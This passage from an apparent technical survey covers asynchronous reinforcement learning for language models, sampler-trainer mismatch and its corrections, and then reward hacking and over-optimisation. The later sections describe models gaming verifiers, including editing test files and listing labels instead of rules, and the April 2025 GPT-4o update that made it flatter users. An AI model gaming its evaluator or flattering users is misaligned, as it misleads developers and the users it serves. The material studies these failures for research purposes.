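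The actual gain depends on how much of the cycle is spent on generation. In Li and colleagues' synchronous runs with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, a step took 50.4 seconds, including 6.5 seconds of generation. An asynchronous run with capped importance ratios, which sent new weights to the sampler after every step, took 43.7 seconds per step. The 6.7 seconds saved, or 13%, is almost exactly the generation time. Responses in these runs had at most 377 tokens. Reasoning models write much longer responses, so generation takes up more of the cycle and asynchronous training can save more time.

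Sampling and training can partly overlap without any lag. A program can compute gradients for finished responses while the sampler is still generating others, as long as it updates the weights only after the batch is complete. *Periodic Asynchrony* (2025) runs sampling and training concurrently while keeping every response on-policy, and claims substantial gains in throughput with comparable training results.

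Older samples aren't necessarily worse training data. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) reports that a simple method designed for old samples matched or beat GRPO on competition mathematics and code generation while using fewer samples.

### Equal weights, unequal probabilities

The sampler and the trainer are usually different programs. Engines such as vLLM are built to generate text quickly, while the trainer has to compute gradients, so each uses its own routines for the same mathematical operations. Computers round after every operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. Even a single program may change the order when the batch size changes. Engineers sometimes quantise the sampler, storing its weights at lower precision to save memory and time, which increases the difference between the two programs' results.

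*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) tested whether such differences can ruin a run by themselves. It compared vLLM with VeXact, a sampler built for the study whose log-probabilities match the trainer's to the last bit. VeXact uses the same model code as the trainer and always adds numbers in the same order. The comparison used one update per batch so that there was no policy lag.

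With a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the vLLM run improved until step 280 and then declined. Its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its validation reward on problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, fell from 0.293 to 0.067. The VeXact run reached a training reward of 0.753 and a validation reward of 0.534. The same contrast appeared with a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The two engines' log-probabilities differed very little on average, but for a few tokens in a batch the difference was close to 1 nat, a probability ratio of about 2.7.

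The researchers also trained the smaller model with GRPO, making several updates per batch, and tried two denominators for the ratio. When the denominator used probabilities recomputed by the trainer, the reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 within 650 steps, partly recovered, and dropped to nearly zero after step 1,665. When it used probabilities recorded by the sampler, the reward fell to about 0.4 and stayed there. With VeXact, the reward stayed at about 0.93. Runs with other seeds, another dataset and a Llama model supported the result.

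Recomputing fails because the ratio is then calculated as if the trainer's probabilities had produced the samples. The researchers found that this distorted the loss differently for tokens with positive and negative advantages. During the first 700 steps, the estimated divergence between the current and old policies stayed close to that of the VeXact run even though the reward was already falling, so monitoring the divergence would not have revealed the problem.

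Using the sampler's probabilities fixes the denominator, but the gradient still comes from the trainer's software. A change that raises a token's probability in the trainer may not raise it in the sampler. In the first ten steps of a run on grade-school mathematics, 17.3% of token probabilities moved against the sign of their advantage after an update, compared with none when using VeXact. The absence of any such moves with VeXact is surprising because tokens share weights, so updates for other tokens can also move a probability the wrong way.

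### When the ratios stop helping

An importance ratio is reliable only if a few large values don't dominate the batch. The effective sample size measures this. For n samples with weights w, it is

effective sample size = (Σ w)² / ( n · Σ w² )

The effective sample size equals 1 when all the weights are the same and 1/n when one of the n samples has all the weight. Weights of 1, 1, 1 and 7 give 10² / (4 × 52) = 0.48, so the four samples are worth about as much as two equally weighted ones. For the sampler with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 in the opening example, the ratios are 0.56 and 5, and the effective sample size is 0.36 on average.

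Stale samples lower the effective sample size because the ratios spread out as the active model moves away from the sampler. In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that a collapsing effective sample size reliably predicted noisier gradients. Their method, VCPO, reduces the learning rate as the effective sample size falls and chooses the baseline that minimises the remaining noise. They report stable training on samples up to 128 updates old.

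The average lag can be a misleading substitute for the effective sample size. If token lags were normally distributed, the effective sample size would be e^(2μ), where μ is the mean lag, and it would fall below one half at a mean lag of −0.35 nats. (The mean is negative because, on average, the sampler gave the sampled tokens a higher probability than the current model does.) In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, the effective sample size fell below one half at a mean lag of only −0.15 because a few tokens had very large ratios.

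### How policy lag feeds on itself

The two parts of the gap develop differently during training. Li and colleagues measured a steady numerical discrepancy of about 0.02 nats per token for a sampler quantised to 8 bits, while the policy lag of a sampler that kept its initial weights grew by two orders of magnitude.

The discrepancy depends on the software, which doesn't change. The lag depends on the trainer's own updates. If an update is biased, it can move the weights further than it should, which increases the lag and makes the next update more biased still. Let Δ be the total change in the weights since the sampler last received new ones, η the learning rate, g the correct gradient and b the bias that remains after correction. To a first approximation,

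Δ_next = Δ + η · (g + b), where b ≈ −M · Δ

The matrix M depends on the correction. In directions where M is negative, the bias pushes the weights further in the direction they have already moved. Suppose the correct gradient moves the weights 1 unit per step in one of these directions, and the bias adds 10% of the distance already covered. The weights will have moved 15.9 units instead of 10 after 10 steps, and 443 instead of 40 after 40 steps. Copying the current weights to the sampler resets Δ to zero.

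With score centering, the growth comes mainly from tokens with below-average advantages. When training lowers such a token's probability, an up-to-date sampler would draw it less often, and the trainer would then lower it less often, but a stale sampler keeps drawing it at the old rate, so the trainer keeps lowering its probability. An importance ratio prevents this because it shrinks along with the token's current probability. After 20 steps with score centering, the mean lag was −0.66 nats for tokens with negative advantages and −0.37 for those with positive advantages. With importance ratios, the two groups were about equal.

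In this approximation, the learning rate and the number of steps affect the weights only through their product. When Li and colleagues halved the learning rate, the weights followed the same curve at half the speed. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) similarly found that in asynchronous training, the boundary between stable and collapsing runs lies at a constant product of the learning rate and the interval between weight transfers. An engineer who doubles that interval should therefore expect to halve the learning rate.

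### Quantised and stale samplers compared

Li and colleagues tested the corrections on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, with rewards of 1 and −1. They trained models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters for 40 steps and repeated each configuration three times. Each step used eight responses to each of 64 prompts and made one update. One sampler stored its weights in 8 bits but received new weights after every update. Another, the stale sampler, used ordinary precision and was due for new weights only every 64 steps, so it kept its initial weights for the whole 40-step run.

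To measure the damage, they computed the KL divergence between each trained model and a model trained on-policy, then divided it by the divergence between two independent on-policy runs. A ratio near 1 means the correction did no detectable harm. They also measured accuracy on 64 new puzzles. Each cell gives the ratio, then the accuracy, after 40 steps.

| Correction | 0.6B, 8-bit sampler | 0.6B, stale sampler | 1.7B, stale sampler |
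|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy training | 1.0; 46.5% | 1.0; 46.5% | 1.0; 57.6% |
| None | 12.7; 26.4% | 345; 0.2% | not run |
| Importance ratio, capped at 2 | 0.7; 43.2% | 4.5; 20.9% | 115; 0.5% |
| Score centering | 0.8; 46.5% | 31.7; 12.2% | 7.6; 15.9% |
| Capped ratio and centering | 1.1; 46.0% | 2.1; 32.0% | not run |
| DLC | not run | 1.9; 31.7% | 0.6; 51.9% |
| Untrained model | 8.2% | 8.2% | 33.4% |

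Score centering works well with the quantised sampler because the discrepancy is small and constant. Once centering has removed the drift, the remaining error is also small and doesn't build up. With the stale sampler, the remaining error grows with the lag and feeds back into the lag.

The capped ratio handles a stale sampler better, but only for a while. In the 1.7-billion-parameter runs, the effective sample size fell below one half at step 11, when the model also began to diverge from on-policy training. By step 30 the divergence was 152 times the normal level.

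PPO shows the opposite weakness when its ratio uses the trainer's probabilities at the sampler's weights. The clip then limits the lag, but the ratio leaves out the numerical discrepancy, so the drift from that discrepancy remains. Li and colleagues use this to explain an experiment in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* in which PPO coped with a stale sampler but collapsed with a quantised one. Their own PPO runs used the trainer's probabilities just before each batch, and with the stale sampler they reached 699 times the normal divergence. The explanation fits both results, although Li and colleagues tested the trainer's probabilities at the sampler's weights as the denominator only as part of a larger method.

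That method, the discrepancy-lag correction (DLC), centers the numerical discrepancy and separately applies PPO's clip to the lag ratio. It copies the trainer's weights to the sampler when the effective sample size of the lag ratios falls below one half. The weights were copied once in each 1.7-billion-parameter run, between steps 20 and 36.

The copy matters because the other corrections act only on tokens the sampler draws. Without it, two of the three runs fell below the untrained model's accuracy and produced answers of about 26 tokens. The divergence measure didn't register either collapse, because it used text from the old sampler. When Li and colleagues examined text from the trained models, about 90% of the divergence from the initial model came from tokens the initial model would almost never have written.

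In these experiments, DLC was slower and less accurate than on-policy training. A DLC step took 113 seconds, compared with 50 for on-policy training, though about 19 of the 113 seconds were spent on a computation whose result the program didn't use. Copying the weights after every step took only 1.2 seconds. A sampler this stale makes sense only where copying is slow or generation takes most of the time. When the sampler received new weights after every step and could be at most four versions behind, DLC reached 55.9% and the capped ratio 52.9%, compared with 56.8% for on-policy training. These were single runs, and DLC's steps took nearly twice as long as the capped ratio's.

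A test with an 8-billion-parameter model, also with one run per method, makes the accuracy ranking less certain. It also shows that a model can end up far from the on-policy result and still solve the puzzles. With the stale sampler, score centering ended at 89 times the normal divergence, but its accuracy was 51.4%, about the same as the capped ratio's 51.0% and slightly above DLC's 49.6%. VCPO reached 42.6%.

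Forty steps are also too few to show whether the numerical discrepancy stays harmless. Li and colleagues' on-policy baseline sampled with vLLM at ordinary precision, and a similar setup collapsed after hundreds of steps in the comparison with VeXact. The account of how lag grows is convincing for short runs on small models, but it needs testing on longer runs.

### Why mixture-of-experts models suffer more

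In an ordinary, or dense, model, a small rounding difference normally causes a small difference in the output. In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain several alternative sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. If two experts are almost tied, the same rounding difference can change which one the router selects. The token then passes through different weights, which can change the routing in later layers as well.

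Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often the trainer and the sampler chose different experts in a mixture-of-experts Qwen1.5 model with 24 layers and four active experts per layer. The choices differed in an average of 3.7 layers per position and matched in all 24 layers at only 8% of positions. The log-probabilities that the two programs gave to the most likely next tokens differed by more than 0.5 nats in 9.9% of cases, compared with 0.003% in a dense model from the same family.

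The differences grew with the number of layers that disagreed. The share of differences above 0.5 nats was 4.5% where all the layers agreed and 18.5% where at least seven disagreed. Routing disagreements at a given position can't fully explain the differences there, since the spread was about three times the dense model's even where all the layers agreed. Disagreements earlier in the text may account for some of this, but Yu and colleagues couldn't isolate their effect. They also didn't force the two programs to use the same experts, so the evidence is correlational.

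### A cap that depends on confidence

A fixed cap on the ratio treats confident and unconfident tokens differently. Let p be the trainer's probability for a token at the sampler's weights, q the sampler's probability and k = p/q their ratio. Yu and colleagues measure the gap in log-odds, where the log-odds of p are log[ p / (1 − p) ]. If ε is the trainer's log-odds minus the sampler's, then

k = p + (1 − p) · e^ε

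The same ε gives a large ratio for an improbable token and a ratio near 1 for a probable one. In their measurements, the typical size of ε changed by less than a factor of two between the least and most confident tokens, while the typical size of log k changed by a factor of about 300,000. They therefore cap e^ε at the same value, 1 + λ, for every token. In terms of the ratio, this becomes

weight = min( k, 1 + λ · (1 − p) )

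With their default of λ = 2.3, the cap and the ratios at ε = 1 and ε = 3 are as follows.

| Trainer's probability p | Ratio at ε = 1 | Ratio at ε = 3 | Calibrated cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.55 | 18.2 | 3.07 |
| 0.50 | 1.86 | 10.5 | 2.15 |
| 0.99 | 1.02 | 1.19 | 1.02 |

The calibrated cap leaves all three tokens unchanged at ε = 1 and reduces all three at ε = 3. A fixed cap of 2 would reduce the first token even at ε = 1 and leave the third unchanged at ε = 3, although the engines differ just as much on that token.

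Yu and colleagues measured how unstable uncapped ratios would be on 510,915 tokens from a partly trained mixture-of-experts model. The mean of e^ε was 7.07 and the mean of its square was 9.2 million, so a few tokens accounted for nearly all of the total. Multiplying by 1 − p reduces these values to 0.16 and 22.9. The mean squared ratio is then at least 22.9 and the mean ratio is at most 1.16, so the effective sample size is below 6%. Ratios above 1 produced 99.96% of the variance. Small ratios need no adjustment, and when Yu and colleagues raised them, accuracy fell far below the untrained model's.

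For very confident tokens, the formula's cap is so close to 1 that it acts on rounding errors in the stored log-probabilities. Yu and colleagues therefore keep the factor 1 − p from falling below 0.005. Without this limit, their first model's average accuracy dropped from 34.8% to 29.0%.

### Comparing the remedies

Yu and colleagues trained three mixture-of-experts models on grade-school mathematics problems, varying only the correction. The table gives average accuracy in percent on five mathematics benchmarks over three seeds.

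| Remedy | What it does | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | | 28.9 | 35.2 | 67.8 |
| None | | 31.0 | 35.8 | 68.3 |
| Exact ratio | Weights each token by k | 32.5 | 35.5 | 68.7 |
| Truncated ratio | Caps k at 2 | 31.4 | 36.0 | 69.1 |
| IcePop | Drops tokens with k outside a fixed range | 34.2 | 36.7 | 69.0 |
| Truncated sequence ratio | Caps the product of k over a response | 32.3 | 36.0 | 69.0 |
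| GSPO | Replaces the token objective with one for whole responses | 28.9 | 36.5 | 69.2 |
| FP16 | Computes at higher precision | 31.0 | 36.1 | 68.5 |
| Calibrated cap | Caps k according to confidence | 34.8 | 37.2 | 69.9 |

The calibrated cap has the highest average for every model, but its lead over IcePop is only 0.4 to 0.9 points, and the standard deviations across seeds range from 0.25 to 0.73. The lead also depends on λ. On the first model, the other positive values that Yu and colleagues tried scored 32.5% to 34.1%, all slightly below IcePop. The evidence for correcting the ratio in some way is stronger than for this particular cap.

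The ratio for a whole response accumulates small errors from its tokens. With Li and colleagues' 8-bit sampler, the total discrepancy on long responses was 8.9 nats, a factor of about 7,000, yet it had no measurable effect on the gradient beyond ordinary noise. Capping the product of the token ratios would have cut or nearly erased many usable responses. Rejecting a response when its accumulated mismatch is too large can still help. In *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference*, the best combination capped individual token ratios and also rejected whole responses this way, and it closely followed the VeXact run. Rejection worked better when it was based on the numerical discrepancy alone than on a ratio that also included the policy's movement. The thresholds remain hard to choose without a run like VeXact for comparison.

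Other remedies reduce the discrepancy itself. FP16 numbers have three more binary digits of precision than BF16, the usual format in training, so rounding errors are smaller. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, using FP16 barely improved on no correction, perhaps because higher precision doesn't guarantee that both programs choose the same experts. Routing replay ensures that they do by recording the sampler's choices and making the trainer use them. This requires storing every token's choices, and Yu and colleagues describe the method but don't test it. Software that makes the two programs' results match exactly, like VeXact, removes the whole discrepancy, but fixing the order of operations makes it slower.

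None of this removes policy lag. To do that, a program has to send new weights to the sampler, limit the age of its samples, or make smaller updates. A penalty for moving away from the reference model can also stabilize asynchronous training, as Shah and colleagues found in their runs.

### Errors that the ratios miss

An importance ratio requires the sampler and the trainer to compute probabilities for the same tokens. Some systems convert the sampler's tokens to text, which the trainer then tokenises again. The same text can have several tokenisations. If the sampler generates "un" and "happy" but the trainer splits the text into "unh" and "appy", the trainer computes probabilities for tokens the sampler did not generate, and the stored log-probabilities no longer match them. Li and colleagues avoid this by passing the token IDs directly to the trainer.

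The choice of responses for a batch can also bias training. Suppose half of the answers to a problem are correct and the wrong ones take twice as long to generate. A trainer that starts when half of the answers have arrived trains mostly on correct ones. Discarding responses because of their reward has a similar effect. Every token may have a ratio of exactly 1, since the current model wrote it with the current software, but the batch no longer represents what the model writes. The remedy is to choose responses without regard to their length or reward, even if that means waiting for the slow ones.

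## When the score rises and quality does not

The evaluator's score stands in for what developers want, such as a helpful answer or a working program. Reward hacking raises the score without doing what the score was meant to measure. In some runs quality falls while the score keeps rising, which researchers call over-optimisation. Both are instances of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A coding error in the reward can have similar effects, but the evaluators discussed here work as built.

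### How training finds an evaluator's mistakes

Suppose a verifier wrongly accepts one response in a thousand. Someone who checks thirty responses by hand will probably find no mistakes, but a batch of 512 has a 40% chance of containing at least one, and a hundred batches contain about fifty. Training treats each of them as a success. If such a response is the only accepted one in a GRPO group of eight, its advantage is 2.65, compared with 1 for a correct response in a group where half succeed. Training therefore reinforces a rare mistake on a difficult prompt unusually strongly. The updated model writes similar responses more often, and the verifier accepts those too. This can happen even if the model has no information about the verifier.

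Reward models can also fail because they learn from comparisons between an earlier model's responses, and the active model's responses become less and less like those as training goes on. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model may give higher scores to longer answers without limit. In other experiments with InstructGPT's setup, they had seen trained models write very long answers to questions that called for short ones.

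Ordinary noise in the scores causes a milder problem. If the score is the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, then

expected gain in quality = gain in score × Var(quality) / ( Var(quality) + Var(noise) )

If the noise in the score has the same variance as true quality, responses that score 2 points above average are on average only 1 point better. Quality still rises with the score, though, so this kind of noise can't explain a fall in quality. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the reward model's errors on unfamiliar text.

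The typical mistakes depend on the evaluator. A reward model overrates features that accompanied good answers in its training data, such as length. It can also overrate agreement, because users' feedback sometimes favours more agreeable responses, as OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledged. It may overrate neat headings and lists too, if labelers tended to choose answers that had them.

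A verifier usually checks only part of a task and accepts any response that gets that part right. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) cites test suites that accept programs which pass only the visible tests, and answer checkers that reward a correct result reached by invalid reasoning. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) describes an example from Helff and colleagues in which a model had to infer a general rule from labelled examples. The verifier checked only whether the response gave the right labels for those examples, and trained models often listed the labels instead of giving a rule.

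Judging models can react to superficial features. Zhao and colleagues found that some judges accepted non-word symbols and generic phrases that open a chain of reasoning.

A reward model can also make larger mistakes than a verifier that outputs 0 or 1. Its score normally has no upper limit, so a single mistake can outweigh many good answers. The verifier can score a wrong answer as high as a correct one, but no higher.

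### The true score rises and then falls

Measuring over-optimisation takes many human judgments, so Gao and colleagues used a model in place of people. Their "gold" reward model, with 6 billion parameters, came from Ouyang and colleagues' work on InstructGPT. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They kept a tenth of these comparisons for testing and used the rest to train "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then used PPO to train a 1.2-billion-parameter active model against a proxy, and scored its responses with both the proxy and the gold model. Most runs had no penalty for diverging from the reference model.

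The gold score rose at first, peaked and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, the gold score followed

gold score = d · ( a − b · log d )

where the initial model's score is zero. (Gao and colleagues write α and β for a and b, but their β is not the penalty coefficient.) The coefficient a sets the initial gain, and b sets how quickly over-optimisation reduces it. The slope is zero where log d = a/b − 1, and the gold score there is b · d. The score is back at its starting value where log d = a/b, which is always at e² ≈ 7.4 times the divergence of the peak. The table takes a = 1 and three made-up values of b.

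| b | Divergence at the peak (nats) | Gold score at the peak | Divergence where the gain is gone (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 1.4 | 55 |
| 0.4 | 20 | 1.8 | 148 |
| 0.3 | 106 | 3.1 | 786 |

In the PPO runs, larger reward models had about the same a but a smaller b, so the gold score peaked later and higher. The table shows how much even a small decrease in b can help. Gao and colleagues could predict the peak because b changed smoothly enough with the number of parameters.

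Training the reward model on more comparisons also helped, though the trend was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size barely did better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the results, but making four passes over the same comparisons instead of one did not. The size of the active model mattered less than expected. A 6-billion-parameter model started out better than a smaller one and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

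Gao and colleagues also tested best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the initial model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without any training. The gold score then followed d · (a − b · d), with different coefficients. They chose this formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it still held when they tested it with n up to 60,000. PPO moved much further from the initial model than best-of-n did for the same gain or the same damage. A divergence that is safe for one method may therefore be too large, or needlessly small, for another.

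A separate set of PPO runs varied the KL penalty. A stronger penalty made the gold score level off earlier, but at any given divergence the gold score was the same as without a penalty. Gao and colleagues compare this to early stopping. The penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence, so a developer watching only the proxy would have seen an improvement that the gold score didn't show. They caution that this result may depend heavily on the training settings. PPO's clip also slows the drift from the initial model, and it seemed to cause less over-optimisation than the explicit penalty, though they couldn't explain why.

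Later work found a similar rise and fall without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted Gao and colleagues' formula to methods that train directly on preferences, such as DPO, and used GPT-4's choices between responses in place of the gold score. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d did about as well. The rise and fall is therefore better established than the logarithm in the formula. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, but correcting the objective for length didn't reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse, so length can't be the whole explanation. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues did not find an explicit law for the amount of preference data.

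The gold model is a limitation of the original experiment. It has the same architecture as the proxies, so its scores may resemble theirs more than people's judgments would. Its scores also count as correct by definition, whereas real labelers sometimes choose a response that only appears to do what they wanted. Training on human choices adds this error, which the experiment leaves out.

### When large errors are too common

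The penalty is supposed to keep the active model where the evaluator's errors are small. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the score as the true quality plus an error, and shows that whether the penalty works depends on how often the reference model's responses have very large errors.

In the favourable case, large errors are extremely rare and independent of quality. Suppose that quality and error both follow a standard normal distribution over the reference model's responses. The penalised optimum multiplies each response's probability by exp(score/β), which moves the mean of each distribution from 0 to 1/β. The mean score is then 2/β and the divergence is 1/β². At β = 0.5, mean quality is 2, the mean score is 4 and the divergence is 4 nats. Mean quality equals the square root of the divergence, so it grows like the a · d term in Gao and colleagues' formula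 and never falls.

Kwa and colleagues prove that as the KL penalty's weight β approaches zero, mean quality grows without limit if quality has no upper limit, quality and error are independent, and both are light-tailed. A distribution is light-tailed if the probability of exceeding t shrinks at least exponentially as t grows. The result favours training with a KL penalty, but it doesn't show that the penalty prevents a decline in quality, because under these conditions weakening the penalty far enough always raises quality.

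If the errors are heavy-tailed, very large ones are rare, but common enough that a model can favor them while staying close to the reference model. The table shows how far a model diverges from the reference model when it raises the total probability of all responses with an error above t to 10/t and otherwise writes as before. It compares an error that exceeds t with probability 1/t³ (heavy-tailed) with one that does so with probability e⁻ᵗ (light-tailed).

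| t | Probability of an error above t in the new model | Divergence, heavy-tailed | Divergence, light-tailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0024 nats | 10.0 nats |

The mean score rises by about 15 in both heavy-tailed cases and by about 10 in both light-tailed ones. With heavy tails, the model can gain those 15 points with almost no divergence, leaving 99.99% of its responses unchanged. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. Increasing β doesn't help in principle, because the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's responses is infinite at every β, so the normalising sum Z is infinite too and the penalised objective has no finite maximum.

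To find out whether real reward models have such errors, Kwa and colleagues tested two open ones, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. On 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, the larger reward model's scores were roughly normally distributed, with no sign of a heavy tail. Its scores on 30,000 sequences of random tokens were harder to classify. They also searched for high-scoring token sequences with a method for finding adversarial inputs. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but the chat model would almost never write it. Using it in 1% of responses would raise the average score by only about 0.02 while adding 13 nats of divergence. These two reward models don't seem open to an exploit that raises the score with little divergence, although the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts.

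In practice, training is also less likely to find the exploit than the theorem might suggest. In the table's heavy-tailed case, the reference model writes a response with an error above 1,000 once in a billion times, so a run of a million responses would probably not include one. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that score and divergence both grow during training. Limiting the score to a fixed range rules out heavy tails, but it can also remove real information. In their example of a trading program, the score would no longer reflect the size of very large gains or losses.

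If the two reward models are light-tailed, heavy tails may not explain the fall that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues think the likelier explanation is that errors depend on quality. In their example, quality follows a standard normal distribution. The error averages zero but varies widely for responses of middling quality, and the other responses have no error. If the standard deviation of that error is 2, about one response in 800 is a middling one that scores above 6, and about one in a billion is an excellent one that does. Selecting for high scores then yields middling quality, even though the errors are light-tailed. They also mention that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

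### Wrong answers that a verifier accepts

The case for the penalty is stronger with a verifier that outputs 0 or 1, and such a verifier can't have heavy-tailed errors. At the penalised optimum, two responses with the same score keep the ratio of probabilities they had under the reference model. Li, Pandey and Chen therefore describe the optimum as a filter that shifts probability from rejected to accepted responses without changing the relative probabilities of the accepted ones. Suppose the reference model answers a prompt correctly 59% of the time and gives a wrong answer that the verifier accepts 1% of the time. At the optimum, the wrong answer's probability can't exceed 1/60, or 1.7%, at any β.

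This protection depends on the scores being equal. If a reward model scores the wrong answer higher, the higher score can outweigh the answer's low probability under the reference model, as in the earlier three-response example.

Even with equal scores, the protection applies to each prompt separately, not to the overall rate of hacking. A reference model that rarely hacks overall may still hack in most of its accepted responses to hard prompts. Suppose it gives a correct answer to an easy prompt with probability 0.50 and an accepted wrong answer with probability 0.05. On a hard prompt, the probabilities are 0.01 and 0.04. Across both prompts, 15% of its accepted responses are wrong. If training makes every response acceptable without changing the ratio of correct to wrong accepted answers on either prompt, that share rises to 45%, because the hard prompt now contributes as many accepted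 responses as the easy one.

Moya and colleagues derive a limit that applies throughout training and not only at the optimum. If training follows the exact gradient and starts from the reference model, then

KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) ≤ (increase in the acceptance rate) / β

| hack rate − reference hack rate | ≤ √( KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) / 2 )

where the hack rate is the probability of an accepted wrong answer. With an initial acceptance rate of 60%, the increase is at most 0.4. At β = 1 the divergence is therefore at most 0.4 nats, and the hack rate can move by at most 45 percentage points. At β = 0.001, the usual value in reasoning recipes, the divergence limit is 400 nats, which guarantees nothing about the hack rate. To keep the hack rate within 5 points by this formula, β would have to be 80, and the model could hardly learn anything.

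The second inequality is loose when hacks are rare, though, because making a very rare response common requires a large divergence. If we group responses into hacks and non-hacks, a divergence of 0.4 nats allows a hack rate of at most 19% when the reference model hacks 1% of the time, and about 4% when it hacks once in a million responses. A reference model that almost never hacks therefore gives real protection, provided the penalty is strong enough to keep the divergence small.

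The penalty limits how much the hack rate can change but not whether it goes up or down. It depends only on the two models' probabilities, which carry no information about which accepted answers are correct. Moya and colleagues make this precise by swapping which answer is labeled correct. If the verifier accepts answers A and B and one of them is wrong, the scores, gradients and updates are the same whichever one it is. An update that moves probability from B to A therefore improves the model if B is wrong and harms it if A is wrong. As a result, no method that uses only the verifier's scores and the model's probabilities can guarantee fewer hacks without losing correct answers, though such a method may still work on a particular task if its assumptions hold.

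In their simulations without a KL penalty, correctness rose along with the score when a tenth of the accepted responses were wrong at the start. It rose and then fell when three tenths were wrong, and fell throughout when half were. Wrong answers contribute to the update in proportion to their share of the accepted responses, so they tend to increase faster when that share is larger. Changing only the features of the responses that the verifier rejects could also hasten the decline or prevent it.

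Moya and colleagues then trained a language model with half a billion parameters to replace digits by given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and every prompt contained a hint with those two digits right and the earlier ones wrong. Before GRPO, they fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 30% correct responses, 30% hacks and 40% rejected responses. After 20 rounds, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. If training had only filtered out the rejected responses from that mixture, about half of the accepted responses would have been correct. Training can therefore end far from the penalised optimum.

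Li, Pandey and Chen offer an explanation for such departures. They trained a tiny transformer, with about 100,000 parameters, on 64 single-digit multiplications. Besides the correct product, the verifier accepted one wrong answer per problem. In some runs each problem had its own wrong answer, and in others all the problems shared one, so the verifier's error rate was the same in both. Before reinforcement learning, an average of 12.8% of each problem's accepted answers were wrong. After GRPO, this share fell by 10 percentage points when each problem had its own wrong answer and rose by 66 points when all the problems shared one.

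The difference arises because the problems share the same model weights. When the verifier rejects a wrong answer on one problem, the update makes that answer less likely there and, through the shared weights, on the problem where the verifier accepts it. If the verifier accepts the answer everywhere, nothing pushes its probability down. The effect disappeared when each problem had its own copy of the model. As a rough rule, training amplifies a wrong answer if the share of its probability on problems where the verifier accepts it is greater than the model's overall acceptance rate. That rate rises during training, so the same error can grow early on and shrink later.

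A KL penalty pulls the model back toward the reference model's mixture of answers, which helps only when that mixture is better than the one training would otherwise reach. In runs with exact gradients and a separate wrong answer for each problem, training had nearly eliminated the wrong answers by itself. Raising β to 0.3 brought them back to their original share and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. The experiment shows that a penalty can do harm in this way, but it doesn't measure how often that happens. It is also very small, its wrong answers came from deliberately contaminated fine-tuning, and the direction of the change depended on the learning rate as well.

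The studies of larger models that Li, Pandey and Chen review disagree about whether training amplifies a verifier's errors. Plesner and colleagues found that verifier noise of up to 20% lowered validation reward by less than one point. Zhang compared leaky and repaired test suites and found evidence that the wrong programs a trained model writes are ones the original model already wrote. Khalifa and colleagues, however, found that reinforcement learning amplified hacking that a small amount of contaminated data had introduced. Li, Pandey and Chen suggest that the difference may lie in how widely a hack works. Zhang's loopholes were specific to each task, while the hack in Khalifa and colleagues' experiment edited the test file and so worked on every task. Li, Pandey and Chen haven't tested this explanation on the larger models.

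The damage may also extend beyond the tasks with faulty evaluators. Li, Pandey and Chen cite a 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, for the finding that such hacking generalises into broader misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with the developers' intentions.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April to reduce the effect, and the next day it began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

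OpenAI trains such updates with several reward signals, and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Adding a useful signal to the reward can make training favor worse answers. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 1.5 and a flattering one 1.0, while user ratings score them 0.3 and 1.0. The main signal alone favors the frank answer, but if each signal counts for half, the flattering answer scores higher, 1.00 to 0.90, and training reinforces it. The ratings may still be accurate for most other answers.

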